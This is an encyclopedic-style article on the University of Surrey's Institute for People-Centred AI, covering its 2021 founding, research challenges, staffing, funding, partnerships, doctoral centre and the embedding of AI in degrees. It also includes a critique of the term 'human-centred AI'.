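# The Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI: founding, mission and development since 2021

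## How the institute was founded and what it set out to do

The Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI (PAI) is a research institute at the University of Surrey in Guildford, England. The university launched it in November 2021 with Adrian Hilton as founding director. Hilton works on computer vision, which is about getting computers to interpret images and video. PAI is a "pan-University" institute, so it draws academics from all the faculties while they keep their posts in their own departments. Its members include engineers, mathematicians, lawyers, vets, sleep scientists and hotel researchers. The institute uses "people-centred AI" to mean work on artificial intelligence that starts from the needs of people and society rather than from the technology. Nearly all the published record of the founding comes from the university, so words like "world-leading" are the university's opinion of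 its own work.

### The groups it grew from

Almost every part of the institute existed before the institute was founded. The oldest is the Centre for Vision, Speech and Signal Processing (CVSSP), which Hilton also directs. It dates from 1987, according to the University of Surrey's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, and works on machine perception, which means getting useful information out of cameras and microphones.

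The University of Surrey's *Human-AI interaction* gives several examples of this work. CVSSP researchers built an image-search network called REMAP, which can find an object in a collection of potentially billions from a single example. The centre came first among 218 teams in the Google Landmark Retrieval Challenge, an image-search contest. In its robotics lab, researchers worked with a large retailer to see whether a robot called Baxter could pick and bag online orders, and they ran a road-legal Renault Twizy as a test car for autonomous driving. Outsiders can look up the contest result, but the description "number one in the UK for computer vision", in the University of Surrey's *Research and challenges*, is harder to assess because the university does not name the ranking there.

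In 2018 the university set up AI@Surrey, a network for AI researchers across its departments. This is the direct ancestor of the institute. The University of Surrey's *Vision and challenges* puts the network at more than 30 research groups. At the centre were the people who work on AI itself, in CVSSP, computer science and mathematics. Around them were groups with a subject of their own to which AI applied:

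- In the Faculty of Engineering and Physical Sciences: the Advanced Technology Institute, chemical and process engineering, the Institute for Communication Systems, mechanical engineering and physics.
- In the Faculty of Health and Medical Sciences: health, nutrition, psychology, sleep and veterinary science.
- In the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences: business and finance, hospitality, the Institute of Sound Recording, language, law, and sociology and criminology.

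Founding the institute meant giving existing groups a shared name, a director and a research agenda, rather than creating and staffing a new department. The sleep researchers, for example, continued to study sleep.

The University of Surrey's accounts of who founded the institute differ slightly. A recent job advertisement, *Research Fellow (Generative Audio AI)*, names CVSSP as the founder and does not mention the wider AI@Surrey network. Elsewhere, the university describes a cross-university effort that built on both. The two accounts are compatible if CVSSP supplied the director and technical core and AI@Surrey supplied the wider expertise. Despite the emphasis on putting people before technology, the institute's core was a laboratory that had worked on the technology for more than thirty years.

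### From September 2021 to the launch

On 22 September 2021 the British government published its first national plan for AI, the *National AI Strategy* (2021). The ten-year plan's stated goal was to make Britain "a global AI superpower". CMS Law-Now's *National AI Strategy step change for the AI economy in the UK* (2021), a law firm's briefing, summarises the plan's three pillars as long-term investment, benefits for all sectors and regions, and effective governance.

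Surrey responded the same day with a press release (University of Surrey, 2021). In it, Hilton welcomed the strategy and said that AI also "poses challenges in areas such as fairness and inclusion". He said Surrey's different approach was to put people at the heart of AI. The release already contained the phrase "people-centred AI" and most of the later mission statement. Although the public launch was still some weeks away, the press office also wrote that "the Institute" built on over 30 years of research, without explaining which institute it meant.

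On 28 October, five weeks after the government's strategy came out, Surrey Research Park (2021), the university's science park in Guildford, announced that the university was launching the institute "in response to" the strategy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the university was already writing about the institute on the day the strategy came out, and the network it was built on was three years old. The strategy looks more like the occasion for the launch than the cause of it. The timing was also convenient, since the Research Park listed attracting government investment among the institute's aims.

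The October notice was mainly an appeal to local companies. The university wanted to hear from firms of any size that used AI about the problems their teams faced, so that it could "align the research of the Institute with the needs of industry". Interested companies could arrange a short video call with Emily Corrigan-Kavanagh, a research fellow in design. The university hoped to turn Surrey and the surrounding area into a "hotspot" for AI.

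Given the slogan, it is a bit odd that an institute that starts from people made one of its first public requests for advice to businesses. The University of Surrey's *The Future Says make AI part of the answer*, a page that presents the new institute to the public, also lists citizens' rights groups among the bodies the university meant to work with. But the appeal to companies came with a named contact and a definite request, and the page has nothing comparable for citizens' groups.

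The institute launched in November with a drinks reception at St James's Palace in London, hosted by the Duke of Kent, who was the university's Chancellor. The University of Surrey's *Surrey Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence (PAI)* describes the guests as "distinguished friends of the University".

It is less clear how much the launch cost the university and who formally approved it. Neither the September press release nor the October appeal includes a figure for the university's own initial investment or a date for a decision by its governing body. One can infer only that planning was well under way before 22 September.

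The institute introduced itself to local organisations early in 2022. Surrey Research Park's *Building Surrey as a national hotspot for AI* (2022), a notice dated 18 January, advertised a roundtable chaired by Andrew Rogoyski, the institute's director of innovation and partnerships. The panellists were Hilton; Corrigan-Kavanagh; Peter Waggett, director of research at IBM; Aftab Ala, a liver and gut specialist who ran research at the Royal Surrey County Hospital; Kathy Slack of Enterprise M3, the local enterprise partnership; Tim Buckley, head of ALCIS Holdings; and Tracey Carr, head of Eco-Shaper.

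The event sold out, according to *Artificial Intelligence experts meet to build Surrey as a national hotspot*, a report from UKSPA, the science parks' trade association. The discussion covered the ethical use of AI, the shortage of skills and quantum computing. David Sampson, the university's pro-vice-chancellor for research and innovation, told the association that the institute would be concerned with how people use AI and who uses it, as well as with developing it. He also said partnerships with businesses would be "critical". By then the university was describing the institute as a hub of more than 250 researchers, roughly the size of the network it had inherited.

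### People before technology

The University of Surrey says the institute aims to make Surrey the "national centre of excellence" for people-centred AI, both in research and in teaching people to use it. The institute's work is based on the belief that AI should start with people rather than technology. The university says this approach allows it to design systems that are "ethical, responsible and inclusive".

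Hilton gives those three broad adjectives a more definite meaning when he explains what worries him. His first example, in the University of Surrey's account of trustworthy AI, is bias. If a company employs more men than women, an algorithm that learns from its records will reproduce the imbalance unless someone deliberately designs the system to prevent it. He also wants people to be able to find out why a system made a decision about them, rather than being told "computer says no" without a reason.

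Hilton is optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. He expects it to automate tedious tasks, push workers to gain new skills and free them to be more creative, though he offers this as a personal view without supporting figures. The University of Surrey is similarly optimistic in its public case for the institute, in which AI "seeks to augment human capability". As part of that case, it cites an Oxford Economics estimate that AI systems could add $4.9 trillion a year to the world economy by 2030.

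### The six grand challenges

The institute divides its work into six "grand challenges", which it says are inspired by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The challenges are trustworthy and responsible AI; AI for education, information and entertainment; AI for health and wellbeing; human–AI interaction; AI for society; and AI and sustainability.

Trustworthy and responsible AI bears on all the institute's other areas of work. Here the institute asks how to make sure that AI benefits everyone, and it holds that three kinds of expert have to work together to do this: those who understand law and ethics, those who can make systems fair and explainable, and those who know the setting in which people will use them. Surrey's lawyers, for instance, study who is to blame when a self-driving car crashes, which might be the inventor or the driver. Some also ask whether the machine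 itself could be to blame.

The University of Surrey's *AI for education, information and entertainment* is about learning and "access to trusted information". It covers teaching and media that adapt to the individual, and retraining for adults whose workplaces AI has changed. The university's *AI for health and wellbeing* focuses on monitoring, diagnosis and care that suit each patient, at home as well as in hospital. One example is the Surrey Sleep Research Centre's work on disturbed sleep as a predictor of cognitive decline.

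Human–AI interaction is closest to CVSSP's earlier work. It concerns how machines can understand people and communicate with them naturally. The university connects it with access for people whom automated services tend to leave out, such as deaf and blind people and speakers of minority languages.

AI for society is by far the loosest of the six. It is officially about business and the workplace, but the University of Surrey's *AI for society* also includes mortgages, blockchain, face recognition, small satellites, mobile phone networks, farming and the hotel trade. Some of this work has obvious human beneficiaries. Bonnie Buchanan, a professor of finance, worked on an algorithm to spare mortgage applicants from showing the same documents repeatedly, which she argued would lower costs and so help low- and middle-income households. Other items, such as the automatic diagnosis of network faults,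 relate to people-centred AI less directly, through the people who use phones.

The University of Surrey's *AI and sustainability* divides sustainability into the sustainability of AI, which means making AI itself less wasteful, and AI for sustainability, which means using AI on environmental and social problems. A workshop in May 2024 dealt mostly with the first, covering how to measure the environmental impact of large models and how to make them use less energy. The University of Surrey's *AI and Sustainability* (2024) announced the workshop as part of one of the institute's six core research areas.

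The six challenges differ in kind. Health is a field of application, trustworthiness is a property wanted in every field, and natural communication is a technical problem. Much of the work under these headings predates the institute. Buchanan's evidence to a US congressional task force on AI, which the university cites under AI for society, dates from June 2019, and a forum for young researchers on the social effects of AI started the same year. This suggests that the challenges began partly as a way of sorting work Surrey's academics were already doing. Hilton's wording was still changing in early 2022. He told UKSPA then that the institute would address fair access to education and trusted information, healthcare for all, financial inclusion, sustainability and the future of work and play, but financial inclusion did not end up with its own heading.

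### Can "people-centred" mark out a kind of AI?

Other organisations shared Surrey's aim of putting people at the centre of AI. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI existed by 2019, and IBM, the European Union and several Dutch universities have all used "human-centred" or "human-centric" for something similar. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks the phrase is confused. Guest set out the argument in a preprint, *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), and published it under the same title in the journal *Behavioral Sciences* in April 2026. Guest criticises the general term and does not discuss Surrey.

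Guest starts by defining AI very broadly, as a relationship between people and technology in which an object seems to take over some part of human mental work, rather than as a type of machine. A calculator counts because without it you would have to do the sum, and an alarm clock counts because people in British towns once paid a "knocker-upper" to wake them. On this definition, all AI involves human thinking. There is always a user, and often there are unseen people too, such as the programmers and the low-paid workers who correct a chatbot's output. The term "human-centred AI" therefore can't distinguish one kind of AI from another.

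Guest therefore asks what a given technology does to the human work it takes over, and has three possible answers:

- *Enhancement* is beneficial, and people typically gain a skill. The abacus is an example: it is useless to anyone who hasn't learned to work the beads, and learning improves mental arithmetic.
- *Replacement* is neutral. The machine does the job and the user's abilities stay about where they were, as with an adult who can already add and uses a calculator.
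- *Displacement* is harmful, because people lose a skill or never acquire it, and the human labour behind the machine tends to disappear from view. Guest's historical case is the women who worked as "computers", doing calculations by hand for NASA and others, until electronic machines took over and histories left the women out.

The same object can move between these. The calculator becomes displacement when it is given to a child who hasn't learned to add, which is why schools keep it away from beginners. This is the best point in the paper because it shifts attention from what a system can do to what happens to the person who relies on it.

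Guest's classification of technologies is weaker than the idea behind it. Guest rates the alarm clock as neutral although it wiped out the knocker-uppers' trade, but rates the electronic computer as harmful largely because of its effect on human computers. The principle is hard to see, unless the clock is judged by its effect on users' skills and the computer by its effect on workers' livelihoods. Guest also classes all language models, image generators and chatbots as displacing, comparing them with essay writing, art and companionship. By the paper's own reasoning, though, the classification should depend on who is using them and what that person could already do. A student who hands in a generated essay has skipped the learning, but a retired engineer who gets help with a letter in a foreign language may have lost nothing.

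"For years," Hilton told the University of Surrey's publicity writers, "the focus has been on learning how to build AI effectively". He wanted to "turn the tables and lead AI research from the human perspective". His case for the institute is about where research begins and who sets the questions, so it can be true even if Guest is right that all AI involves people. Similarly, every branch of medicine involves patients, but it still makes sense to ask whether a particular hospital puts them first.

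Guest's point about definitions does little to weaken Surrey's position, but the other point is harder to answer. Guest argues that human values exist in a system only where people actively uphold them. They "do not come for free", and no method guarantees them. A field that calls itself human-centred therefore has to notice when a technology is displacing people and respond. A project can start with the intention of meeting human needs and still leave people worse off.

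Surrey's own projects give different results on this test. Sabine Braun and colleagues at the Centre for Translation Studies want semi-automatic tools that reduce the mental load on interpreters in hospitals and courts, where a mistake can do serious harm. The University of Surrey says explicitly that the purpose is to support interpreters rather than replace them, so this project at least aims to enhance human work. Braun's team has also explored automatic descriptions of images for blind people, for example on social media, where the pictures would otherwise have no description. It is hard to identify anyone whose work that would replace.

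On the institute's pages about society, however, the University of Surrey looks forward to replacing "complex, error-prone human-oriented network configuration jobs" with full automation. Perhaps the engineers would be glad to be rid of the work, and the university says another of its network tools is meant to help engineers find faults. But it doesn't discuss what would happen to their skills. It is more careful about hotels and tourism, where it says automation raises important questions about future employment.

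CVSSP has also worked with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, on face recognition systems that can identify people without their standing still or looking into a camera. This is convenient for travellers in an airport queue, but not for people who would rather not be identified. Guest's three categories don't help much with that concern, because it isn't about anyone losing a skill. Hilton's "needs of individuals and communities" is broad enough to cover it, but the needs of these two groups conflict.

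## Who belongs to the institute and how it is run

The institute's staff page, the University of Surrey's *People*, is the best public guide to who belongs to it. Job advertisements add some details, such as who does the hiring.

### The leadership team

Hilton leads the institute alongside CVSSP, with three co-directors who also have other work in the university.

Sabine Braun directs the Centre for Translation Studies, whose staff include specialists in computer science, sociology and healthcare communication. Yi-Zhe Song leads SketchX, a computer vision lab, and set up the university's master's degree in AI, which has more than 100 students. He is also the academic contact for the Alan Turing Institute, the national body for data science and AI.

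Joaquin Prada is an epidemiologist who builds mathematical models of how infections spread, especially neglected tropical diseases and diseases that pass between animals and people. Many parasitic diseases have no fully reliable test, so Prada's group uses statistical models to estimate true infection from imperfect test results. The group also uses these models to compare tests.

Prada replaced Inga Prokopenko, who had been a co-director since the launch. In an undated announcement, the University of Surrey called the job "Co-Director (FHMS)", after the Faculty of Health and Medical Sciences, so at least this post is tied to a faculty. The university says the whole team "represents all faculties", and Braun and Song could represent arts and engineering. But Hilton is also an engineer, so two of the four academic leaders come from CVSSP and none comes from law or business.

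The other two members of the team run the non-academic side. Elizabeth James, director of strategy and operations, manages communications, staff, money and what the university calls "culture change". The university also gives James the title of "founder", which adds to the differing accounts of who founded the institute. Andrew Rogoyski, director of partnerships and innovation, deals with outside organisations, intellectual property and new businesses. The institute also has seven support staff, including a technical artist and a manager for online AI training.

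All six leaders were in post at the start of December 2026. The institute's news items from June and July that year, on the University of Surrey's AI news page, include no changes in leadership. The staff page does not give the directors' length of service or explain who appoints them. It also lists no role on the team for anyone from outside the university, such as a patient, an employer or one of the citizens' groups the institute said it wanted to work with.

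### Posts shared with a department

The staff page lists 29 academic staff below the leadership. Ten have job titles in computer vision, video, machine hearing or signal processing, which are CVSSP's fields. Others have titles that pair AI with another subject: Mikolaj Firlej is lecturer in AI and regulation, Bahareh Heravi works on AI and media, Benita Rose Mathew on AI and financial technology, and Erick Sperandio Nascimento on AI for clean air. Five have "People-Centred AI" in their titles.

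The University of Surrey's advertisement for one of these shared posts, *Lecturer in People-Centred AI*, shows how the sharing works. The School of Computer Science and Electronic Engineering recruited for it together with the institute, with interviews in March 2025. The lecturer would do research within CVSSP and teach the School's growing number of computer science undergraduates, as well as its master's students, so their weekly timetable would depend largely on the School. Membership of the institute came with the job.

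More senior recruitment follows the same pattern. In the University of Surrey's August advertisement, *Professor in Artificial Intelligence (Centre for Vision, Speech and Signal Processing)* (2026), the School offered up to £129,434 a year for someone to lead work on "frontier" AI, including large models that handle several kinds of data. The professor would belong to CVSSP, teach for the School and become "a core member" of the institute. The university doesn't explain in the advertisement how a core member differs from an ordinary one.

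The institute sometimes hires staff itself. It was the recruiter in the University of Surrey's job advert *Lecturer in Inclusive Design*, for a new post in a doctoral training centre, a publicly funded programme that trains groups of PhD students around one theme. The lecturer designs and teaches the programme's training in inclusive design, supervises students and contributes to faculty teaching. Haiou Zhu is now listed under that title on the staff page. The institute was also the named employer in the university's advert *Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) Programme Manager* (2025), which offered £47,389 to £56,535 for running the same programme until October 2028. Applicants for both jobs could contact James or Hilton with questions, while Hilton was the only contact for the School's lectureship and professorship.

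These two jobs are the clearest cases of the institute employing people in its own right. Both depend on the doctoral programme, and the manager's contract is fixed-term. By contrast, the lecturer and professor the School advertised for would have had departmental work even without the institute.

### Two kinds of fellow

Surrey Future Fellows are early-career researchers who spend their first three years mainly on research and can then move into a permanent academic post. The scheme is university-wide. In a 2022 advertisement, the University of Surrey announced £10 million to recruit 40 fellows, or £250,000 each. Applicants for the junior grade normally needed a PhD awarded in the previous seven years and had to submit a research proposal of up to two pages. A separate grade was open to more experienced researchers. People-centred AI was one of 13 suggested research areas; others included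 quantum technologies, nutrition and space.

According to the staff page, the university has appointed 30 fellows, six of them jointly with the institute, but it lists only five of the six: Sara Ahmed, Emily Corrigan-Kavanagh, Richard Green, Bingxin Lu and Klara Wanelik. Lu's job title is already "lecturer in computational biology", so perhaps the sixth fellow also moved into an ordinary post and is no longer listed. Corrigan-Kavanagh, who in 2021 was the contact for companies with AI problems, now has a fellowship in designing AI for wellbeing at home.

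The institute appoints Principal Fellows, most of them established academics, from any department to lead work across disciplines. The 20 fellows include Ian Brunton-Smith, a criminologist; Simon Curtis, who works on international relations; Stephen Fay, who teaches Spanish; Lada Timotijevic, who studies food and consumer behaviour; and Prokopenko, the former co-director. Far fewer engineers appear on this list than on the list of academic staff, and it is the best evidence on the page that the institute reaches beyond its technical core. The university says it chose the fellows for their "pan-University expertise" but gives no term of office, budget or duties, so it is hard to tell how much time they spend on institute work.

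### How people and companies join

The university's public pages show no formal membership scheme for staff or companies, and no application form, list of obligations or fee for members. Academics join by appointment, through a shared post or a fellowship, or belong more loosely to the network of AI researchers that Surrey already had. The Future Fellowships had an application process, but it was for a job at the university.

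Companies seem to join by starting a conversation with the institute. When UKSPA reported on the roundtable of early 2022, the institute had already formed several partnerships with firms on the Research Park and wanted more. The report describes no subscription or partnership tiers. The university could have an internal scheme for academics, but it would have little reason to keep one private if it were meant to attract companies.

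This informality makes it easy to take part, since a historian or a vet with an idea about AI needs no new contract, but it also makes it unclear who belongs to the institute. In a June 2026 press release, *Two Surrey computer science experts appointed to national advisory roles*, the University of Surrey calls Nishanth Sastry "a Surrey AI Fellow", but he isn't on the institute's staff page. That page lists Corrigan-Kavanagh under the same title and Wenwu Wang, a professor of signal processing, as a "Core AI Fellow", but defines neither term.

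### Fifty-one, 250 or 300?

A headcount from the staff page takes a little care. It has four academic leaders, 29 academic staff, five Future Fellows and 20 Principal Fellows, which makes 58 entries. Seven people appear twice:

- Ayse Demirkan, Anjan Dutta, Bahareh Heravi, Erin Ling and Benita Rose Mathew are both academic staff and Principal Fellows. Ling is easy to miss, because the second entry is for "Erin Chao Ling".
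- Richard Green and Bingxin Lu are both Future Fellows and Principal Fellows.

Taking away the seven repeats leaves 51 academics. James, Rogoyski and the seven support staff bring the total to 60 people.

The university's figures are much larger. At the 2022 roundtable it described the institute as a hub of more than 250 researchers, and on its undated vision page it puts the number at around 300. There is no reason to conclude from the three figures that the institute grew by a fifth and then lost five-sixths of its people.

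The 300 are the people in Surrey's "existing AI network", on which the university said the institute "will build". The future tense suggests the university wrote the page around the time of the launch, so 300 may well be the older figure. The 250 seem to be roughly the same people. Both figures are round, and the university doesn't say whether it included PhD students or researchers on short contracts, so rounding or a difference in who was counted could easily account for the gap of 50.

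The 51, by contrast, are named academics, nearly all of them lecturers, professors or fellowship holders. The list leaves out PhD students and most of the researchers who work on particular grants. CVSSP alone had more than 150 researchers, according to the 2025 lectureship advertisement, about three times the number of people on the institute's list. Sastry's absence shows that the list is incomplete even for senior staff. To show growth, the university would have to publish lists for two different years, using the same rules about who counts.

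### What sharing people makes possible, and what it blurs

The case for shared appointments is strongest where a job falls between departments. An engineering school might not think to hire a specialist in inclusive design, and a design department might not want to pay for one who spends most of their time training AI students. The institute could create that post because it had a programme that needed it. Prada's plans are similar. He wants to strengthen links between health researchers and the institute, and to improve AI skills at every level of his faculty, including the use of generative AI in teaching. A co-director who already works among vets and medical researchers is better placed to do this than a visiting computer scientist.

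The drawback is that it is hard to tell which work is the institute's. A summer 2026 study of AI-generated video is an example. Programs that produce video one frame at a time have to be fast, so developers often train them against a slower model that scores their output. The slower model usually has access to the whole finished clip, including camera movements that weren't yet available to the fast model when it produced an early frame. When the researchers withheld this later information from the slower model, the fast one followed camera commands more accurately.

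In its press release *AI video camera control accuracy improved* (2026), the University of Surrey presents *Context-Matched Distillation* (Bandyopadhyay, Ren and colleagues, 2026) as a collaboration between the chip company NVIDIA and "SketchX in the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI". The paper gives the Surrey affiliation as "SketchX, CVSSP, University of Surrey", without naming the institute. Eight of the ten authors list only NVIDIA, Hmrishav Bandyopadhyay lists both organisations, and Song lists only Surrey.

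Both labels are accurate, since Song co-directs the institute and his lab is part of CVSSP. But a search for papers under the institute's name would miss this one, even though a count of press releases would include it.

The same double labelling appears elsewhere. John Collomosse, who works on proving where images and videos come from, belongs to both CVSSP and the institute and also directs a national research centre on the digital economy. The University of Surrey's *Research Fellow in Advanced Audio Systems* gives the institute as the named partner in CoSTAR, a national laboratory for creative technology, but places the researcher at CVSSP. A post with "people-centred AI" in its title may also be listed outside the institute: the university's research repository files Xiatian Zhu's under the School.

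News stories overlap as well. At least three items from the last week of June 2026 appear on both the institute's list and the University of Surrey's list for CVSSP, so adding up the two lists would count some work twice. These items cover the two advisory appointments, robots that identify materials, and an award for efficient computing. The institute's list carries AI news from the whole university, including stories about bacterial biofilms and a dental company.

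Having two affiliations is ordinary and harmless for a researcher, but it matters more to a funder or reader who wants to know what the institute has added. The inclusive design post probably wouldn't exist without the institute, while SketchX's video research probably would, because the lab had its own leader and a large industrial partner. Most of the institute's work falls between these two cases, and the people best placed to judge how much of it depended on the institute have little incentive to do so. The School cites its publications when it recruits professors, the institute needs achievements to justify its name, and Hilton directs both the institute and the centre with which it shares the most credit.

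## Funding, training and partnerships since the launch

Outsiders cannot easily check the university's headcounts, but the other organisation in a grant or partnership has its own records. These help to distinguish what the institute won from what it inherited.

In April 2023 the institute joined the Turing University Network, a group of thirty universities that the Alan Turing Institute had just set up. Donna Brown, the Turing's director of academic engagement, said in the University of Surrey's *Institute for People-Centred AI Joins Turing University Network* (2023) that the network would allow universities to collaborate on research, skills and public engagement "where interests align". Hilton expected membership to strengthen the institute's ties with other AI researchers and speed up its work. Neither mentioned a grant, a new post or a joint project, so membership seems to have brought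 contacts and some prestige, but no money.

### Two partnerships older than the institute

Surrey had won two large partnerships before the institute launched. The Centre for the Decentralised Digital Economy (DECaDE) opened on 1 October 2020, thirteen months before the launch. Surrey leads it with the University of Edinburgh and Digital Catapult, a technology innovation agency. DECaDE (2020) reported £4 million in funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, and £6 million from industry.

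Anyone can now sell, rent or publish online, but usually through a platform whose rules they have little say in. DECaDE's researchers studied whether technologies such as blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, could make these markets fairer. The projects in DECaDE's *Centre for the Decentralised Digital Economy* include tracing where an image came from and helping people carry their professional reputation from one job to the next.

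In its brochure, DECaDE (2024) described itself as a five-year centre within CVSSP, but its programme ran until the end of June 2026. In Design Informatics' *DECaDE*, the Edinburgh partners report more than 56 papers, three jointly filed patents and £583,000 in further funding. Some of the institute's members contributed to this work, including DECaDE's director, John Collomosse, but the institute had no part in winning the original award.

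Lancaster University's *BBC Prosperity Partnership* dates the other partnership, AI4ME, from 1 October 2021 to 30 September 2026, so it began about a month before the institute's launch. Surrey, Lancaster and the BBC worked together on "object-based" media, in which a broadcaster handles the parts of a programme separately so they can be combined differently for each viewer. Someone who is hard of hearing, for instance, might turn up a football commentator and turn down the crowd.

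According to Research Live's *BBC researching personalisation with Lancaster and Surrey universities*, CVSSP would develop AI to separate the sounds and images, while Lancaster would build the network to deliver the results. Hilton, identified in the article as director of CVSSP, led the project. The University of Surrey's *Surrey to lead AI research Prosperity Partnership to enable future personalised media* made a partly commercial case for the project, citing the popularity of Netflix and BBC iPlayer and calling personalisation key to engaging mass audiences.

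The University of Surrey's *AI4ME research project* values the partnership at £15 million and says 16 companies would help by sponsoring PhD students, testing prototypes or lending facilities. According to Research Live, businesses and universities also paid into the scheme, which funded nine such partnerships, so the £15 million was not a public grant to Surrey. The institute now names AI4ME as an example of its external collaborations in the University of Surrey's *Collaboration*. That is fair, since nearly all the work took place after the launch, but it doesn't show that the institute attracted the money.

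### The doctoral centre

The institute runs the Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Digital Media Inclusion with StoryFutures, a storytelling and media unit at Royal Holloway, University of London. The centre's subject follows on from AI4ME, since both concern media that adapts to the person using it. The centre focuses more on people whom ordinary media serves badly because of their age, language, disability or neurodivergence.

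UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, chose the centre in stages. In May 2023, UKRI (2023) included Hilton's outline in its list of successful proposals, and that autumn Surrey's centre was one of the twelve it funded. Queen Mary's proposal on drug discovery, Huddersfield's on sustainable transport and Leeds's on medical diagnosis were also on the May list but were not among the twelve.

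The government announced the winners on 31 October, the day before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Paul Scully, the technology minister, visited Surrey to mark the occasion. In *Ministerial visit marks launch of transformative AI training programme*, the University of Surrey promised more than 80 PhDs and over 50 partner organisations. Yi-Zhe Song became the centre's first director.

The size of Surrey's grant is less clear because UKRI announced only totals for all twelve centres, £117 million of public money and £110 million from partners in cash or in kind. An equal split would give each centre £9.75 million of public money, but this is only a rough guide because UKRI didn't say that it divided the money equally. The figure is plausible for Surrey, since living costs for 80 students over four years would come to about £7.9 million at the £24,780 a year offered to the 2025 intake,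 before fees, staff and training.

*CDT for AI in Inclusive Digital Media*, the University of Surrey's slides for the U3A (a movement of learning groups for older people), describes an eight-year programme with up to 80 studentships in five yearly intakes. That averages up to 16 students a year, the same as the number of scholarships listed in Royal Holloway's *Inclusive AI media opportunity for PhD students* for the first intake, in 2024.

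Three full intakes would have brought in 48 students by autumn 2026, but the universities' recruitment material gives only targets, not the number of students who have started. The University of Surrey's current page for the centre, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Digital Media Inclusion*, lists 15 project titles as "a selection", so the actual number is probably between 15 and 48.

The next recruitment round closes at 4pm on 18 December 2026, with workshops and interviews in January. Eligible UK students will receive £30,000 in 2027–28, thanks partly to TechFirst, a government skills programme. Students charged international fees will receive £25,805. The centre pays both groups' fees.

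Applicants don't need a computing degree. For the 2025 intake, they had to write a case study of up to 600 words on one way AI could make media more inclusive and what might go wrong. According to Royal Holloway's *UKRI AI*, staff based 50% of the assessment on academic achievement and experience, 30% on motivation and the case study, and 20% on how well the applicant would fit into a mixed team. Shortlisted applicants then worked on a problem in small groups as part of the selection.

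### From a company's problem to a PhD

Staff choose broad PhD project areas in response to problems that industry has raised. Each new student then discusses the topic with possible supervisors, which leaves some room to change it.

Students from different disciplines also work in teams on short "challenges" alongside their PhDs. A partner brings a problem, such as a service that some customers can't use, and staff help turn it into a research question. The team then works with the partner on a prototype, report or design. According to the slides for the U3A, a challenge lasts three to six months and the partner shares the cost. The University of Surrey's *Industry partnerships* says challenges now run every autumn and spring, and that the centre has organised 13 so far.

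Partners have asked how to simplify media with AI and how to adapt a story without losing what its author intended. They also asked, "How do we identify and adapt to target audiences – should we?" Whether to adapt matters because a service needs to know quite a lot about people before it can do so. The partners raised privacy as well.

In one challenge, students worked with the Bridewell schools on a closed AI system to support learning and critical thinking in English and science. Final Pixel, a production company, said that its challenge gave it the confidence to apply for funding, and that it won a grant to develop a proof of concept. This is more useful than general praise, but the university selected the comments and included none from partners whose challenges led to no results.

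The PhD topics vary widely. One student is studying why people under 25 avoid the news and how AI might help counter this. Another is designing explainable medical systems with patients and radiologists, and a third is working on an AI mental health assistant for older adults that uses personalised storytelling. "Spotting Good AI Images Before They Finish" and "PhysicsSliders: Learning Physical Controls" seem from their titles to be closer to ordinary computer vision.

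Royal Holloway lists 53 founding partners, including the BBC, NVIDIA, Samsung and Blesma, a charity for limbless veterans. Two are individuals, Lord Puttnam and Sir Peter Bazalgette, which leaves 51 organisations, just enough to support the claim of "50+".

The entry *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Digital Media Inclusion* in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a directory of British humanities research, raised the figure to more than one hundred in July 2026 but named only about half that many. The number may well have grown, since Nationwide, the building society, and RNID, a charity for deaf people, have taken part in challenges without being on the original list. But a list of names doesn't distinguish a company that pays for a project from one that attended a meeting.

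In its slides for the U3A, the university also offers the public an invitation similar to the one businesses received in 2021. It asks older people to help design challenges, talk to students about their own difficulties and judge the results, and gives Andrew Rogoyski's email address as a contact. The slides don't show how many people took part or whether their involvement changed anything, but the invitation is much closer to starting with people's needs than a list of corporate partners is.

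Surrey has other PhD funding in the same field. The University of Surrey's *PhD Studentship* (2025) advertised a Leverhulme scholarship in AI-enabled digital accessibility, which covers fees and living costs and provides £10,000 for research and training. This scheme is separate from the doctoral centre's and has a different funder.

### A computing hub and the problem of totals

In July 2025 Surrey won £3.9 million for a national training hub in accelerated computing, which uses specialised chips to do very large calculations. The hub trains the technical staff who build and maintain these systems for researchers. Oxford, Sheffield, Imperial and Bristol are partners.

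The hub award went to the wider university. The University of Surrey (2025) named Dean Roe and Jaydeep Mody of its Research Computing Services as the hub's co-leads, and mentioned the institute only as part of Surrey's reputation in AI. UKRI confirmed that it was putting just over £6 million into two hubs, at Surrey and Durham. That is consistent with Surrey's figure of £3.9 million, though Surrey said only that "a majority share" of this came from UKRI.

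The institute's income cannot be calculated by adding up all these sums. DECaDE and AI4ME total £25 million, but Surrey won both before the launch and shared them with other organisations. The computing hub belongs to another part of the university.

Counting CoSTAR, a creative technology laboratory in which the institute is a partner, would inflate the total even more. The University of Surrey's 2023 announcement of the doctoral centre, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Digital Media Inclusion*, described CoSTAR as a £51.1 million government investment, but that was the cost of the whole national laboratory, whose partners also included Pinewood Studios, BT and Abertay University. Of the awards discussed here, only the doctoral centre is both large and clearly the institute's own work since the launch, and UKRI's announcement doesn't give the centre's share of the £117 million.

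### AI in every degree

The institute set out to make Surrey a national centre for research and for teaching people to use AI. Its most direct link to taught degrees is Song's master's in AI, but this is a university degree, and the School of Computer Science and Electronic Engineering appears to do most of the teaching.

In September 2026, the university began teaching AI in all its degrees, from foundation year to postgraduate. The University of Surrey's *AI to be embedded in discipline-specific ways* (2026) gives examples. Politics students ask ChatGPT to explain an election result, then check its answer against survey data and published research. Civil engineers use language models to suggest designs for a six-storey hotel and check every suggestion with their own calculations. In a business module, students use AI to produce a market analysis and marketing plan for a real company, then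 find the mistakes and rebuild the plan themselves.

The university is also changing its assessments. According to Times Higher Education's *Surrey redesigns all degrees to embed ‘discipline-specific’ AI* (2026), English students will still write essays but may also have to hand in annotated passages, early drafts and notes on their revisions. The new approach applies to both existing and new students.

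Annika Bautz, the pro-vice-chancellor for education, has been the main public advocate of the change. In Wonkhe's *AI literacy is not enough*, she worries that students can now produce an essay or code without knowing enough to judge whether it is any good. Guest has a similar concern about technology that stops people from acquiring a skill. Asking to see the drafts is a sensible response, although a determined student could presumably generate those too.

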